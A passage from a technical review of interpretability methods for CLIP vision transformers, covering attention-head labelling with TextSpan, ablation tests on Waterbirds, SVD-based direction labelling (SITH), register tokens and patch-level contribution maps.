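Small lists provide a better test. Gandelsman and colleagues compared the ChatGPT sentences with two other pools of 3,498 entries, one of the most common English words and one of random vectors, using list sizes from 10 to 60. The ChatGPT sentences gave higher accuracy at every size. The random pool is a fairly demanding comparison, because TextSpan also picks the best of its vectors in each round. So the sentences lie closer than chance to the directions a head uses to tell ImageNet classes apart. But accuracy depends only on the space that the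 chosen sentences span together, so a list could give high accuracy even if its individual sentences were poor names for what the head writes.

A fourth pool contained 28,767 sentences describing the individual ImageNet classes without naming them. It needed fewer sentences per head to reach a given accuracy, but this advantage had nearly disappeared by 60 sentences. Some advantage is expected because the pool was written for the same classes as the test.

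### Removing and keeping heads

A stronger test of a label is to remove the head and see whether the model loses the property the label names. Gandelsman and colleagues did this with Waterbirds, a dataset of bird photographs pasted onto backgrounds of water or land. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. Models often rely on the background, so they do badly on landbirds in front of water and waterbirds in front of land. The usual measure is worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy among the four combinations of bird type and background.

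They read the TextSpan lists, marked the heads that seemed to concern geographic location or kind of place, and mean-ablated the direct effects of those heads. For comparison, they ablated ten random heads, repeated this five times and kept the best result.

| Worst-group accuracy | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/14 | ViT-H/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact model | 45.6% | 47.7% | 37.2% |
| Best of five random ablations | 52.3% | 57.7% | 37.0% |
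| Location heads ablated | 57.5% | 72.9% | 43.3% |

An improvement alone is weak evidence that the labels are correct, because removing ten random heads from ViT-L/14 also raised worst-group accuracy by as much as ten points. *Not All Attention Heads Are What You Need* (2025) found a similar effect in a retrieval task, where ablating the 144 heads of a ViT-B model one at a time could raise average recall by up to 1.2%. The evidence for the location labels is the further gain over random ablation, which is about 15 points in ViT-L/14 but only five or six in the other two models.

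The results for the four groups make the weak gain in ViT-H/14 easier to understand.

| Bird and background | ViT-L/14, before and after | ViT-H/14, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on water | 93.1% → 92.1% | 69.8% → 62.3% |
| Waterbird on land | 66.2% → 77.8% | 37.2% → 43.3% |
| Landbird on water | 47.7% → 72.9% | 71.0% → 87.9% |
| Landbird on land | 94.8% → 94.9% | 96.4% → 98.0% |

Removing the location heads from ViT-H/14 reduced the influence of the background. The accuracy gap between the two backgrounds shrank from 33 to 19 points for waterbirds and from 25 to 10 points for landbirds. Worst-group accuracy hardly reflects this because the model also mistakes many waterbirds on water for landbirds, and removing the heads made that slightly worse. Overall accuracy rose in all three models, for example from 77.0% to 84.1% in ViT-H/14.

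Basile and colleagues ran the opposite test, keeping 5% of the heads in OpenCLIP's ViT-L and setting every other contribution to zero. They ranked heads by how closely each one's contribution followed the full embedding within the space spanned by the class names, which required no labelled images. On MNIST, the selected heads classified 84% of the digits correctly, compared with 54% for the whole model and 25% for an equal number of random heads. The full embedding evidently contains a good deal that interferes with recognizing digits. On SUN397, a dataset of scenes, the selected heads did worse than the whole model (69% against 74%), but their average over ten datasets was higher (73% against 70%).

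These experiments support the claim that some heads specialize in location or digits. The evidence for the shape and texture labels in ViT-L/14 is weaker because it consists mainly of the TextSpan lists and retrieved pictures.

### Searching for pictures with one head

An ordinary image search with CLIP compares whole embeddings, so it mixes every kind of similarity. Gandelsman and colleagues instead ranked pictures by the dot product between what a single head adds to the query picture's embedding and what it adds to each other picture's embedding. For one query, ranking with a color head returned pictures of black-and-white objects, while ranking with a counting head returned pictures with two objects.

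*Quantifying and Enabling the Interpretability of CLIP-like Models* (Madasu, Lal and colleagues, 2024) presents a tool that combines all the heads with the same label. Given a picture of a tiger, the tool's color search found other pictures that share its orange, black and green. In searches for pandas that used a single head, one head returned pictures with similar colors and another returned pictures of animals.

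The examples are easy to understand, and they show that heads can rank pictures in clearly different ways. But neither paper scores the results against human judgments, so the examples don't show how often a head's ranking matches its label.

### Scoring how specialized a head is

Reading 64 lists by eye is slow and leaves room for wishful interpretation, so in the later paper *Pruning the Paradox*, Madasu and colleagues proposed a numerical measure of specialization, the Concept Consistency Score. TextSpan supplies five sentences for a head, and ChatGPT names the concept they share, guided by five hand-labelled examples. Three other language models (GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet) then judge whether each sentence fits that concept. The score is the number of sentences, from 0 to 5, that all three accept.

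In the OpenCLIP ViT-L/14, 33% of the late heads have the full score of 5, compared with 25% in OpenAI's model of the same size and 17% in OpenAI's ViT-B/32. To check the judges, one author assessed 100 sentences from each of three models and agreed closely with the judges, with a Cohen's kappa above 0.8 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance). This check covers only whether a sentence fits a name, so it doesn't establish that the name describes the head.

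Madasu and colleagues then pruned heads by setting their attention weights to zero and running the rest of the network as usual. The outputs of later layers could therefore change, unlike in the Waterbirds test. Pruning also removed the constant part of each head's contribution.

| Model and dataset | Intact | Heads scoring 5 pruned | Heads scoring 0 or 1 pruned |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI ViT-B/16, CIFAR-100 | 68.2% | 51.7% | 65.4% |
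| OpenAI ViT-B/16, Country-211 | 22.8% | 10.7% | 21.8% |
| OpenCLIP ViT-L/14, CIFAR-100 | 83.4% | 80.1% | 83.3% |
| OpenCLIP ViT-L/14, Country-211 | 26.4% | 16.4% | 25.7% |
| OpenCLIP ViT-B/16, CIFAR-10 | 82.8% | 78.9% | 75.4% |

The last two columns compare groups of different sizes, so the comparison is not fair. The OpenCLIP ViT-L/14 has 21 heads that score 5 and only three that score 0 or 1. In the last row, pruning the six low-scoring heads did more harm than pruning the 13 high-scoring ones. It is better to compare pruning the high-scoring heads with pruning an equal number of random heads. Pruning the high-scoring heads did more harm in that comparison too, although the difference was smaller in larger models. Madasu and colleagues do not say whether they drew the random heads only from the last four layers. If some came from earlier layers, the comparison also reflects differences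 between layers.

The most specific result came from Country-211, where the task is to name the country where a photograph was taken. Pruning only the location heads of OpenAI's ViT-B/16 lowered accuracy from 22.8% to 14.1%, while pruning heads with unrelated labels had little effect. The difference was much smaller for object heads. In ViT-B/32, pruning them lowered CIFAR-10 accuracy by 1.6 points, compared with 0.6 for location heads and 0.4 for color heads.

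The paper's title refers to a second finding that the heads with the highest scores also drive social bias. Madasu and colleagues matched photographs of people with the names of about 100 occupations and computed MaxSkew, which measures how over-represented the most favored group is among the top results. In OpenAI's ViT-B/16, pruning the high-scoring heads lowered racial skew on the FairFace dataset from 64.6 to 55.6. But racial skew rose slightly in OpenAI's ViT-L/14, from 59.3 to 59.8, and on a second dataset the gender skew of ViT-B/16 rose from 0.81 to 2.03. The bias tables don't report the effect of pruning random heads. Pruning the high-scoring heads also makes the model worse at many tasks, so some of the reduction in skew may reflect poorer matching of people to occupations.

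The score depends heavily on the name ChatGPT gives the head. Of the 21 heads with a full score in OpenCLIP ViT-L/14, four are named "Descriptions", "Descriptive" (twice) and "Visual", which fit almost any sentence about a picture. One of these four is head 9 of layer 23, whose list in Gandelsman and colleagues' paper includes sentences about a cathedral, a reptile, a seagull and a clover. ChatGPT named another head with an equally mixed list "Diverse", and that head scored no more than 1.

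Labelling can have a large effect on the scores, as a comparison with an earlier measure shows. In 2024, Madasu and colleagues judged by hand how many of each head's five sentences matched its label. At least three matched for 56% of the heads in the OpenCLIP ViT-L/14 and 17% in the OpenCLIP ViT-B/16. In the 2025 scoring, 84% and 77% of the heads in the same two models scored 3 or higher. The weights had not changed, so the difference must come from the labelling and judging, perhaps along with small changes in the lists. Both measures rank the OpenCLIP ViT-L/14 highest for consistency, but they disagree about which of the smaller models come next.

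Ma, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *DeAR*, avoid asking a language model for a name. They collect TextSpan phrases for the heads in the last four layers of a ViT-B/16 and group them by meaning, using a separate sentence encoder and a clustering algorithm. This gives 12 groups, of which they select five as core attributes: color, shape, texture, object and location. Each phrase on a head's list goes to the nearest group. If $P(c_j)$ is the share of phrases in group $j$, the head's concept entropy is

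$$H = -\sum_{j} P(c_j)\log_2 P(c_j)$$

A head whose phrases all fall into one group has an entropy of 0 bits. An even split between two groups gives 1 bit, and an even split among five gives 2.32 bits. Ma and colleagues call low-entropy heads attribute heads, high-entropy heads generalization heads, and those in between mixed heads.

They use these roles to adapt CLIP to new tasks from a few examples. They add learned tokens for the five attributes to the late layers, give each attribute's heads access to the matching token, and block the generalization heads from accessing any of these tokens. The table gives average accuracy on 11 datasets, for the classes used in training and for new ones.

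| Access to the new tokens | Training classes | New classes | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| No late heads | 81.25% | 80.12% | 80.68% |
| All late heads | 85.31% | 76.98% | 80.93% |
| According to role | 85.94% | 79.73% | 82.72% |

Treating heads differently according to their roles works better than treating them all alike. But the comparison does not include randomly assigned roles, so shielding any similar number of heads might help as much.

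### Heads in models without a text encoder

To run TextSpan on vision transformers that have no text encoder, Balasubramanian and colleagues use the linear maps into CLIP's space that they train for each component. The maps $f_i$ minimize

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[1-\cos\Big(\sum_i f_i(c_i),\, z_{\text{CLIP}}\Big)\Big] + \lambda\sum_i \big\|f_i^{\top}f_i - I\big\|_F$$

where $c_i$ is the contribution of component $i$, $z_{\text{CLIP}}$ is CLIP's image embedding and $I$ is the identity matrix. The first term pulls the sum of the mapped contributions towards CLIP's embedding of the same picture. The second is the penalty that keeps each map close to a rotation.

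DeiT, a transformer trained on ImageNet's labels, can be used to check the maps to CLIP. Its own classifier has a vector for each of the 1,000 classes, so TextSpan can use these vectors as its pool and label the components without CLIP. Balasubramanian and colleagues compared the resulting ten class names per component with the ten found after mapping to CLIP. On average, 18.5% matched exactly. Maps trained without the second term gave 15.5%, and a single map shared by all components gave 8%. Two random sets of ten classes would agree on about 1%, so the maps do preserve some information about the components. But most names didn't match, though some were close, so labels found through these maps are much less certain than those for CLIP's own heads.

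Balasubramanian and colleagues also argue against giving each component a single label. In the models they studied, many components encode the same property, and individual components of Swin and MaxViT do not respond strongly to any one property. They therefore score every component on every property. To score a component on "color", they embed a few phrases such as "blue color" and "red color", then project both the component's contribution and the full representation onto the space spanned by those embeddings. The score is the correlation between the two projections across many images.

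They used these scores to repeat the Waterbirds test, ablating the ten components of each model most closely tied to location but not to birds. They also rebuilt the dataset to remove backgrounds that already contained birds.

| Worst-group accuracy | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 50.7% | 74.4% |
| DeiT | 73.3% | 81.5% |
| DINO | 80.0% | 91.1% |
| DINOv2 | 96.7% | 97.8% |
| Swin | 83.4% | 87.1% |
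| MaxViT | 77.7% | 81.4% |

The gain for CLIP is twice the 12 points that Gandelsman and colleagues obtained with a model of the same size when they chose heads by reading their labels. The cleaner dataset may account for some of the difference, and ranking heads by score may have picked better ones. The smaller gains are hard to interpret because the table doesn't include random ablations, which improved CLIP's worst group in the earlier test.

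### What a label depends on

TextSpan can only return sentences from its pool. When Balasubramanian and colleagues used ImageNet class names, one component's list included "wardrobe", "medicine cabinet", "refrigerator" and "bathtub". A reader might guess that the component responds to indoor scenes, but no entry in the pool describes them. The original pool has a different weakness, because Gandelsman and colleagues added sentences of the kinds they had already noticed. A color head can more easily get a list of only colors when the pool contains many of them. A property with one sentence in the pool can never fill a list, however strongly a head writes it. The pool's makeup therefore affects every score based on agreement among a head's sentences.

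The choice of images matters because TextSpan measures variance across them. Basile and colleagues compared the main directions of each head's output on ImageNet with those on 13 other image sets, including satellite photographs, traffic signs and random noise. The early heads' directions were almost always the same. Similarity fell with depth, so the late heads, which researchers label, are also the ones whose output changes most between image sets. Head 11 of layer 22, the color head in the table of roles, behaved very differently on a set of mostly gray drawings.

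Gentile and colleagues criticize TextSpan for depending on the images used, and label directions within a head using only the head's weights. For head 7 of layer 22, where TextSpan finds winter, spring, autumn and summer, the strongest direction in the weights gets labels such as "late december" and "winterwear". So at least for this head, the seasons do not come only from the choice of images.

A single label also works better for some heads than for others. Basile and colleagues took the first principal component of each late head's output, the direction along which it varies most, and described it with five sentences from the same pool. For head 8 of layer 22, the letter head, these sentences were almost identical to TextSpan's list for the whole head, so one direction accounts for nearly all of the head's role. For head 8 of layer 20, the two lists differed substantially, which suggests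 that the head's output combines several directions with different meanings.

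## The separate directions inside one attention head

A single label covers a whole attention head, but each head in ViT-L/14 can write along 64 independent directions. A color head needs different directions for red and blue, and some of its 64 may have nothing to do with color. Basile and colleagues labelled the second principal component of each late head's output, which is the direction of greatest variation after the first component. For head 2 of layer 23, whose TextSpan list consists mostly of animals, the labels include "A wolf" and "Image with an ant", but also "A capacitor" and "A spiky texture". Removing this head to remove animal concepts would therefore also remove what it writes about capacitors and textures.

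Gentile and colleagues presented SITH (Semantic Inspection of Transformer Heads) at the computer vision conference CVPR in 2026. The method takes the directions from a head's weights and labels each one with a few phrases.

### From weights to directions

Everything a head copies from a token passes through its value-output matrix $W_{VO}$. Singular value decomposition (SVD) rewrites this matrix as a sum of simple operations, 64 of them in ViT-L/14:

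$$W_{VO} = \sum_{j=1}^{64}\sigma_j\, v_j u_j^{\top}$$

For a token $z$, operation $j$ computes the dot product $u_j\cdot z$, multiplies it by the singular value $\sigma_j$, and writes $v_j$ scaled by the result. If $\sigma_j$ is 3 and the dot product is 2, the head writes $6v_j$. If the dot product is −2, it writes $-6v_j$, which points the opposite way. So the head reads along $u_j$ and writes along $v_j$. Gentile and colleagues call $u_j$ and $v_j$ the left and right singular vectors, and focus on the right ones because these affect the embedding directly. The last four layers contain 4,096 such pairs.

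*Traveling Words* (2023), an earlier study of a language model, tried to read heads this way. It found no interpretable pattern in the first layer and only one interpretable head in layer 5, but most heads in layer 11 were interpretable. It also points out that flipping the signs of both $u_j$ and $v_j$ leaves the matrix unchanged. A label for $v_j$ therefore describes only one end of an axis, and the head may write the other end just as often.

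SVD also makes a head's writing directions perpendicular. The directions for concepts such as red and orange need not be perpendicular, so one SVD direction may mix several concepts. If two singular values are almost equal, a tiny change in the weights can turn their directions into mixtures of each other.

To compare a direction with text, Gentile and colleagues apply the final layer normalization and the projection $P$, scale the result to length 1, and subtract the average image embedding. They also subtract the average text embedding from the embedding of each phrase, to reduce the effect of the modality gap. The average image embedding comes from CC12M, a large collection of captioned web images, so the method does use some data, although they call it "data-free". Subtracting the average image embedding is a heuristic, because a writing direction describes a change in an embedding, not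 the position of an image. After this subtraction, the results for $v_j$ and $-v_j$ are no longer exact opposites.

### Choosing the phrases

Gentile and colleagues label a direction $\hat v$ by rebuilding it as a weighted sum of a few phrase embeddings $\hat\gamma_i$, with no negative weights. A simpler label would be the list of phrases whose embeddings lie nearest to the direction, but if the direction combines two concepts, those phrases may all describe the same one.

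A standard algorithm for this is non-negative orthogonal matching pursuit, which others have also applied to whole embeddings. Each round picks the phrase with the largest dot product with the residual $r$, the part of $\hat v$ not yet rebuilt. The algorithm then recomputes the weights of all the chosen phrases and updates the residual. (TextSpan is closely related. Basile and colleagues proved that, apart from light modifications, it is the version of matching pursuit that rebuilds many vectors with one shared list.)

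SITH uses a modified version called COMP (Coherent Orthogonal Matching Pursuit). If $S$ is the set of phrases chosen so far, COMP picks the phrase with the highest score

$$\text{score}(\hat\gamma_i) = r\cdot\hat\gamma_i + \frac{\lambda}{|S|}\sum_{k\in S}\hat\gamma_i\cdot\hat\gamma_k$$

The added term is the average similarity to the phrases already on the list, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. In the first round $S$ is empty, so only the first term applies. This rule follows the paper's pseudocode; the equation in the main text also divides the first term by $|S|$.

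In an invented example, a direction $\hat v$ = (0.98, 0.20, 0) is mostly "red" with a little "telephone". Every method picks "red" first, which leaves the residual (0, 0.20, 0).

| Phrase | Embedding | Dot product with $\hat v$ | Dot product with residual | COMP score, $\lambda = 0.3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "red" | (1, 0, 0) | 0.98 | already chosen | already chosen |
| "scarlet" | (0.96, 0, 0.28) | 0.94 | 0 | 0.29 |
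| "telephone" | (0, 1, 0) | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

Plain matching pursuit adds "telephone" and rebuilds the direction exactly. COMP adds "scarlet", as a nearest-neighbor search would, although "scarlet" doesn't reduce the residual. COMP loses some accuracy here in exchange for a list that is easier to read. But if the telephone part were 0.6, "telephone" would score 0.6 and COMP would choose it too.

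### What the directions look like

Gentile and colleagues take their phrases from ConceptNet 5.5, a database with about 1.35 million entries, and usually choose five phrases per direction with $\lambda = 0.3$. The table gives the three largest weights for four directions in an OpenCLIP ViT-L/14.

| Direction | Phrases and weights |
|---|---|
| Layer 23, head 8, strongest | "pink red" (0.31), "red telephone" (0.16), "red and white factors" (0.15) |
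| Layer 22, head 7, strongest | "late december" (0.19), "winterwear" (0.18), "barren trees in winter" (0.17) |
| Layer 20, head 4, strongest | "two girls" (0.21), "doublepack" (0.21), "two combatants" (0.19) |
| Layer 21, head 11, fourth strongest | "ocean beach" (0.13), "surf culture" (0.12), "sandiego" (0.11) |

The third direction seems to represent "two of something", since its list also includes comedy duos and credit cards. The last direction covers the beaches of southern California, while TextSpan describes its whole head with places from Arizona to Seoul. In head 8 of layer 23, the five strongest writing directions are red, purple, blue, orange and a mixture of yellow and blue. Gentile and colleagues also show color heads in OpenCLIP's ViT-B/32 and ViT-H/14, and a head for numbers in MobileCLIP, a model with a different architecture.

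The reading directions are harder to interpret. In the color head, the direction that writes blue reads yellow, and the one that writes purple reads orange. Gentile and colleagues count these pairs as aligned because both ends are colors. Taken literally, though, a yellow patch would make the head write blue. Flipping both signs doesn't resolve this, because a blue patch would then make it write yellow. The labels may be wrong, since $P$ fits the output of the last layer, while a reading direction applies to tokens at an earlier stage. The phrases also rebuild reading directions slightly less well than writing directions.

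### Testing the labels

Gentile and colleagues measured fidelity as the cosine similarity between a direction and its reconstruction from the chosen phrases. They measured coherence by asking GPT-5-mini to grade each list from 1 to 5 on how clearly its phrases share one theme. They tried lists of 5, 10, 20 and 50 phrases. Nearest neighbors gave coherent lists but poor reconstructions, which hardly improved with more phrases. Plain matching pursuit reconstructed the directions well, but its lists were less coherent even with five phrases. COMP came between the two on both measures.

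The coherence grades are weak evidence that the labels are correct. COMP selects phrases partly because they resemble those already on the list, and the judge gives higher grades to lists whose phrases resemble one another. The judge is given the phrases and their weights, but not the direction or any pictures, so a coherent list that described the wrong concept could still score 5.

Fidelity is a more direct test of the labels. Even with 50 phrases, no method fully reconstructed every direction, and Gentile and colleagues suggest that some directions partly encode information that has no counterpart in words. Fidelity rose steadily from layer 20 to layer 23. ConceptNet gave better reconstructions than three smaller vocabularies, including TextSpan's 3,498 sentences. Some of this advantage would arise by chance, because ConceptNet's 1.35 million vectors offer more close matches than a few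 thousand, and the comparison did not include random vectors to control for this.

Replacing all the writing directions in layer 23 with their reconstructions barely changed zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet or on datasets of cars, flowers and pets. But the other 23 layers were unchanged and could still supply much of the information used for classification.

Gentile and colleagues also tested the labels with pictures. For each direction, they retrieved the CC12M images whose class token at that layer pointed most closely in that direction, and asked a language model whether four of them matched the label. Agreement was high in all four late layers and highest in the last. The grading was lenient, since two matches out of four earned the top mark. The class token also contains what every earlier head has written, so a match doesn't show that this head wrote the concept.

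### Editing single directions

Setting $\sigma_j$ to zero removes one direction and leaves the rest of the head intact. For the Waterbirds test, Gentile and colleagues had GPT-5-mini grade the label of every late direction for how strongly it referred to a background or location, then removed the directions whose labels scored 3 or more out of 5. The table also includes Gandelsman and colleagues' original whole-head test, which used mean-ablation.

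| What the edit removes from ViT-L/14 | Replacement | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | None | 47.9% |
| Random directions, as many as with SITH | Zero | 45.1% |
| Heads chosen with TextSpan | Zero | 68.0% |
| Directions chosen with SITH | Zero | 70.6% |
| Heads chosen with TextSpan, original test | Average over images | 72.9% |

When the removed part is set to zero, removing directions gives accuracy 2.6 points higher than removing whole heads. Gentile and colleagues take this as a sign that finer edits work better. But removing whole heads with mean-ablation had already raised accuracy from 47.7% to 72.9%, so the ranking depends on the kind of ablation. Setting a head to zero also deletes the constant part of its output, which puts whole-head removal at a disadvantage. Testing mean-ablation of single directions would settle the matter, but that comparison is missing. The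 choice of directions does matter, since the random edits lowered accuracy by almost three points.

The other edits had much smaller effects. To improve classification, Gentile and colleagues strengthened the directions whose phrases resembled concepts related to the class names and weakened the others by up to a fifth. Accuracy rose from 76.5% to 77.5% on a flower dataset, from 50.1% to 50.9% on textures and from 36.6% to 36.9% on aircraft. Random scaling slightly lowered accuracy on all three datasets.

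They also tried to stop the model from retrieving violent or sexual material. For unsafe image queries, the edited model ranked the matching safe caption in its top ten results 40.4% of the time, up from 38.9% before the edit. Safe-CLIP, which was trained for this purpose, reached 62.3%. For unsafe text queries, the edit raised the rate only from 29.3% to 29.5%.

### What fine-tuning changes

Comparing the directions before and after further training shows whether a model learns a new task with new directions or with the ones it already has. Gentile and colleagues trained the value and output matrices of the last four layers on datasets of flowers, pets and birds, once by adjusting the matrices freely and once with LoRA, which allows only a low-rank change. They then matched each old writing direction with its most similar new one, giving more weight to directions with large singular values.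 The old and new directions remained very similar in every case.

Next they applied SVD to the difference $\Delta W = W_{VO}^{\text{after}} - W_{VO}^{\text{before}}$ and labelled the directions with COMP. GPT-5-mini rated most of them as fitting the new task, so the changes were small but related to it. For example, training on flowers gave "alpine flowers" and "camelia flower", and training on birds gave "black catbird".

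The evidence from Gentile and colleagues supports a narrower claim than their conclusion that fine-tuning mainly reweights existing directions. Their similarity measure gives little weight to weak directions, so a new concept could appear in one without lowering the score much. Their experiment also left the MLPs unchanged, whereas ordinary fine-tuning would alter them. In *CLIP-SVD*, Koleilat and colleagues (2026) provide indirect support for the conclusion. They adapt CLIP by adjusting its singular values, which involves only 0.04% of the model's parameters, and report better few-shot accuracy than earlier methods on 11 natural-image and 10 biomedical datasets. Reweighting can therefore be enough to learn a task, even if ordinary fine-tuning also does other things.

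### How much the head uses each direction

If the class token gives token $i$ the attention weight $\alpha_i$, a head adds

$$\sum_{j}\sigma_j\Big(\sum_i \alpha_i\,(u_j\cdot z_i)\Big)v_j$$

to the class token. SITH reads $\sigma_j$, $u_j$ and $v_j$ from the weights, but the inner sum depends on the picture. A direction with a large singular value contributes almost nothing if few tokens extend along $u_j$, or if the head pays no attention to those that do. The attention weights come from two other matrices, the query and key matrices, which Gentile and colleagues leave for future work.

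The principal components of the letter head, head 8 of layer 22, differ between its output to the class token and its output to the patch tokens. For the class token, the first component corresponds to letters. For the patch tokens, Basile and colleagues found that the first component had labels such as "An irregular shape" and "vast natural landscape", and letters appeared only in the second. The value-output matrix is the same in both cases, and only the attention differs, which changes the mixture of directions that the head writes.

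To see how many directions heads use in practice, Basile and colleagues recorded the outputs of every head in five large vision transformers on 80,000 ImageNet images. The first component explained about half of a head's variance in the early layers but only about 10% in the late layers, so labeling only that component in a late head leaves most of the variation undescribed.

They also estimated the dimensionality of the outputs, first by counting the principal components needed to explain 99% of the variance, and then by using distances between neighboring points, which can account for curved shapes. Points on a circle, for instance, need two principal components but differ only in their angle. The two estimates were close in early layers and diverged in later ones, which suggests that late heads write along curved surfaces that a list of straight directions can only approximate.

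Reweighting the principal components has a large effect when the weights are learned from labelled pictures. The method, ResiDual, takes the components from ImageNet and learns one multiplier for each, while the network and the class-name embeddings stay fixed. Basile and colleagues compared it with coarser adjustments of OpenCLIP's ViT-L.

| What training adjusts | Learned numbers | Average accuracy on ten datasets |
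|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 70% |
| One weight per head | 384 | 84% |
| Components of the finished embedding | 768 | 84% |
| Main components of each head | 13,200 | 91% |
| All components of heads and MLPs | 43,000 | 92% |
| A full linear map of the finished embedding | 590,000 | 91% |

Adjusting components inside heads scored seven points higher than adjusting whole heads. Some of this gain may come from having more parameters to learn, but the full linear map had far more and did no better. On SVHN, the house-number dataset, ResiDual reached 86% and the linear map 75%. Basile and colleagues suspect that the finished embedding lacks some of the information needed to read the numbers, although individual heads still supply it.

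SITH's classification edits also rescale directions inside heads, but they gained at most one point. Smaller gains are expected because the edits use no labelled images and limit how far they weaken a direction. Still, the gap is large enough to suggest that the phrases attached to a direction are so far a poor guide to how much a task depends on it.

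## Which parts of the picture a concept comes from

Labels for heads and directions describe what CLIP writes into an embedding, but they don't show which part of the picture the information came from. Gandelsman and colleagues answer this with the split by patches. They take the dot product of each patch's contribution with the embedding of a phrase $t$:

$$H_i(t) = c_{\text{token}}^{i}\cdot M_{\text{text}}(t)$$

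These numbers, arranged in the patches' positions, form a heat map of how far each position moves the embedding towards the phrase. A picture with 256 patches gives a map of 16 by 16 values. In the earlier example of a red ball on sand, the map for "a red object" is 0.74 at the ball and −0.18 at the sand.

Text embeddings have a lot in common, so part of every map depends little on the phrase. Gandelsman and colleagues therefore subtract the average map for all ImageNet classes from the phrase's map. Because the dot product is linear, this is the same as subtracting the average class embedding from the phrase's embedding before making the map. Subtracting one caption's map from another's shows which patches match one caption better than the other.

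Replacing $c_{\text{token}}^{i}$ with $c_{i,l,h}$ gives a map for a single head. Head 13 of layer 22 in ViT-L/14 is a location head. For one picture, the head's output best matched "Photo taken in Paris, France" out of the sentences on its TextSpan list, and the patches that contributed to this direction showed the Eiffel Tower. TextSpan selects sentences without using positions in the image, so the map is a partly independent check on the label. But Gandelsman and colleagues show only selected examples and don't count how often the patches match the label.

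### Comparing the maps with object outlines

Gandelsman and colleagues ran a larger test on 4,276 ImageNet pictures with annotated object outlines. For each picture, they made a map for a sentence naming its class, marked everything above a threshold as the object, and compared the result with the annotation. They measured pixel accuracy, which is the share of pixels marked correctly, and overlap (intersection over union), which is the area shared by the marked and true regions divided by the total area the two cover.

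| Source of the map | Pixel accuracy | Mean overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 65.67% | 43.83% |
| Grad-CAM, an older gradient method | 70.27% | 44.50% |
| Chefer, Gur and Wolf's method (2021) | 69.21% | 47.47% |
| Patch contributions | 75.21% | 54.50% |

The test measures agreement with object outlines, not whether CLIP used those pixels. If a model recognizes a waterbird by the water around it, an accurate map should highlight the water, which the test would count as an error. The test always supplies the correct class name, so it can't show what a map looks like for something absent from the picture.

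### Patches that hold information from elsewhere

A contribution map can highlight a patch far from the object, because late-layer tokens also contain information from elsewhere in the picture. Suppose an early head copies "dog" from the dog's patches to a patch of sky, and a late head then reads it there. The map will highlight the sky, which is where the late head read the information but not where the dog is.

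In *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023) found an extreme form of this in large vision transformers. In the largest DINOv2 model, about 2.4% of the final patch vectors had a norm (length) above 150, while most had a norm below 100. The high-norm patches looked much like their neighbors and often lay in plain background. Darcet and colleagues trained linear classifiers on single patch vectors to find out what information the high-norm ones contained.

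| What the classifier predicts | Ordinary patch | High-norm patch |
|---|---|---|
| The patch's position | 41.7% | 22.8% |
| The type of aircraft in the picture | 17.1% | 79.1% |
| The picture's ImageNet class | 65.8% | 69.0% |

The high-norm patches hold less local information and more information about the whole picture. Darcet and colleagues think the network learns to recognize patches with little useful content and reuses them as storage. These measurements come from DINOv2, but OpenCLIP models of sizes B and L have similar outliers. *Rethinking the Global Knowledge of CLIP in Training-Free Open-Vocabulary Semantic Segmentation* (2025) reports that such "global" patches in CLIP give the same class prediction as the class token more often than other patches do.

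To remove the outliers, Darcet and colleagues trained models with a few extra learned tokens, called registers, which the network can use for storage and discards at the end. The outliers disappeared from the patches in DINOv2, OpenCLIP and DeiT-III. OpenCLIP's zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet hardly changed (60.1% with registers, 59.9% without).

In *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025) get a similar effect without retraining. In OpenCLIP's ViT-B/16, the high norms first appear after the MLP in layer 6, and fewer than ten of its neurons seem to cause them. Jiang and colleagues add one blank token to the input. They copy each responsible neuron's highest activation to this token and set the neuron to zero everywhere else, which moves the high norm to the new token. Zero-shot accuracy stays at 71.3%. Switching the neurons off without adding the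 token lowers accuracy by about 20%, so the network evidently depends on these high norms.

On the same 4,276 pictures, this change raised the mean overlap of OpenCLIP's attention maps from 34.7% to 40.0% but lowered pixel accuracy from 76.0% to 74.2%. Attention maps show only how much the class token attends to each patch and are the same for every phrase. The result therefore doesn't show how much registers would improve contribution maps, which also depend on what each patch contains.

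The problem may begin before the norms grow. In *Vision Transformers Need Separated Local and Global Information Processing*, Ma, Garg and Lucey (2026) tracked the affected background patches through a DINOv2-L model. These patches first attended strongly to the class token around layers 13 to 15. Their norms rose sharply around layer 17, and the class token began to concentrate its attention on them around layers 18 to 20. Blocking all patches from attending to the class token reduced the average norm of the affected patches from 523 to 124.

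The same block also made OpenCLIP's ViT-L/14 better at matching each patch's final vector to a class name. On the VOC 2012 dataset, mean overlap rose from 33.4% to 40.5%, compared with 35.1% for Jiang and colleagues' registers. This suggests that removing the high-norm outliers still leaves a lot of global information in other patches.

Patches' contributions to the class token locate objects much more reliably than the final patch vectors do. *TraceCLIP* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) compared the two on COCO photographs by checking whether the patch that best matched an object's name lay inside the object's box. In ViT-L/14, the best match was inside the box 68.9% of the time for the last layer's contributions and 14.0% for the final patch vectors. The figure for the last attention layer's output at the patches was 55.5%, but it fell to 13.8% once the network added that output to the patches'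 existing vectors. CLIP's training loss uses only the class token's final state, so training doesn't directly require the final patch vectors to match words.

### Maps from gradients

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Grad-ECLIP*, build their maps from gradients, which measure how the image-text similarity $S$ would respond to a small change inside the network. They use the last attention layer, where $v_i$ is the vector available to be copied from patch $i$ and $o$ is the layer's output to the class token:

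$$H_i = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\lambda_i\sum_c w_c\,v_{ic}\Big), \qquad w_c = \frac{\partial S}{\partial o_c}$$

The weight $w_c$ is the change in similarity per unit change in the $c$-th number of the output. The sum therefore estimates how much patch $i$ would raise the similarity if the head copied it. The factor $\lambda_i$ reflects how well the patch matches the class token's query, and ReLU replaces negative results with zero.

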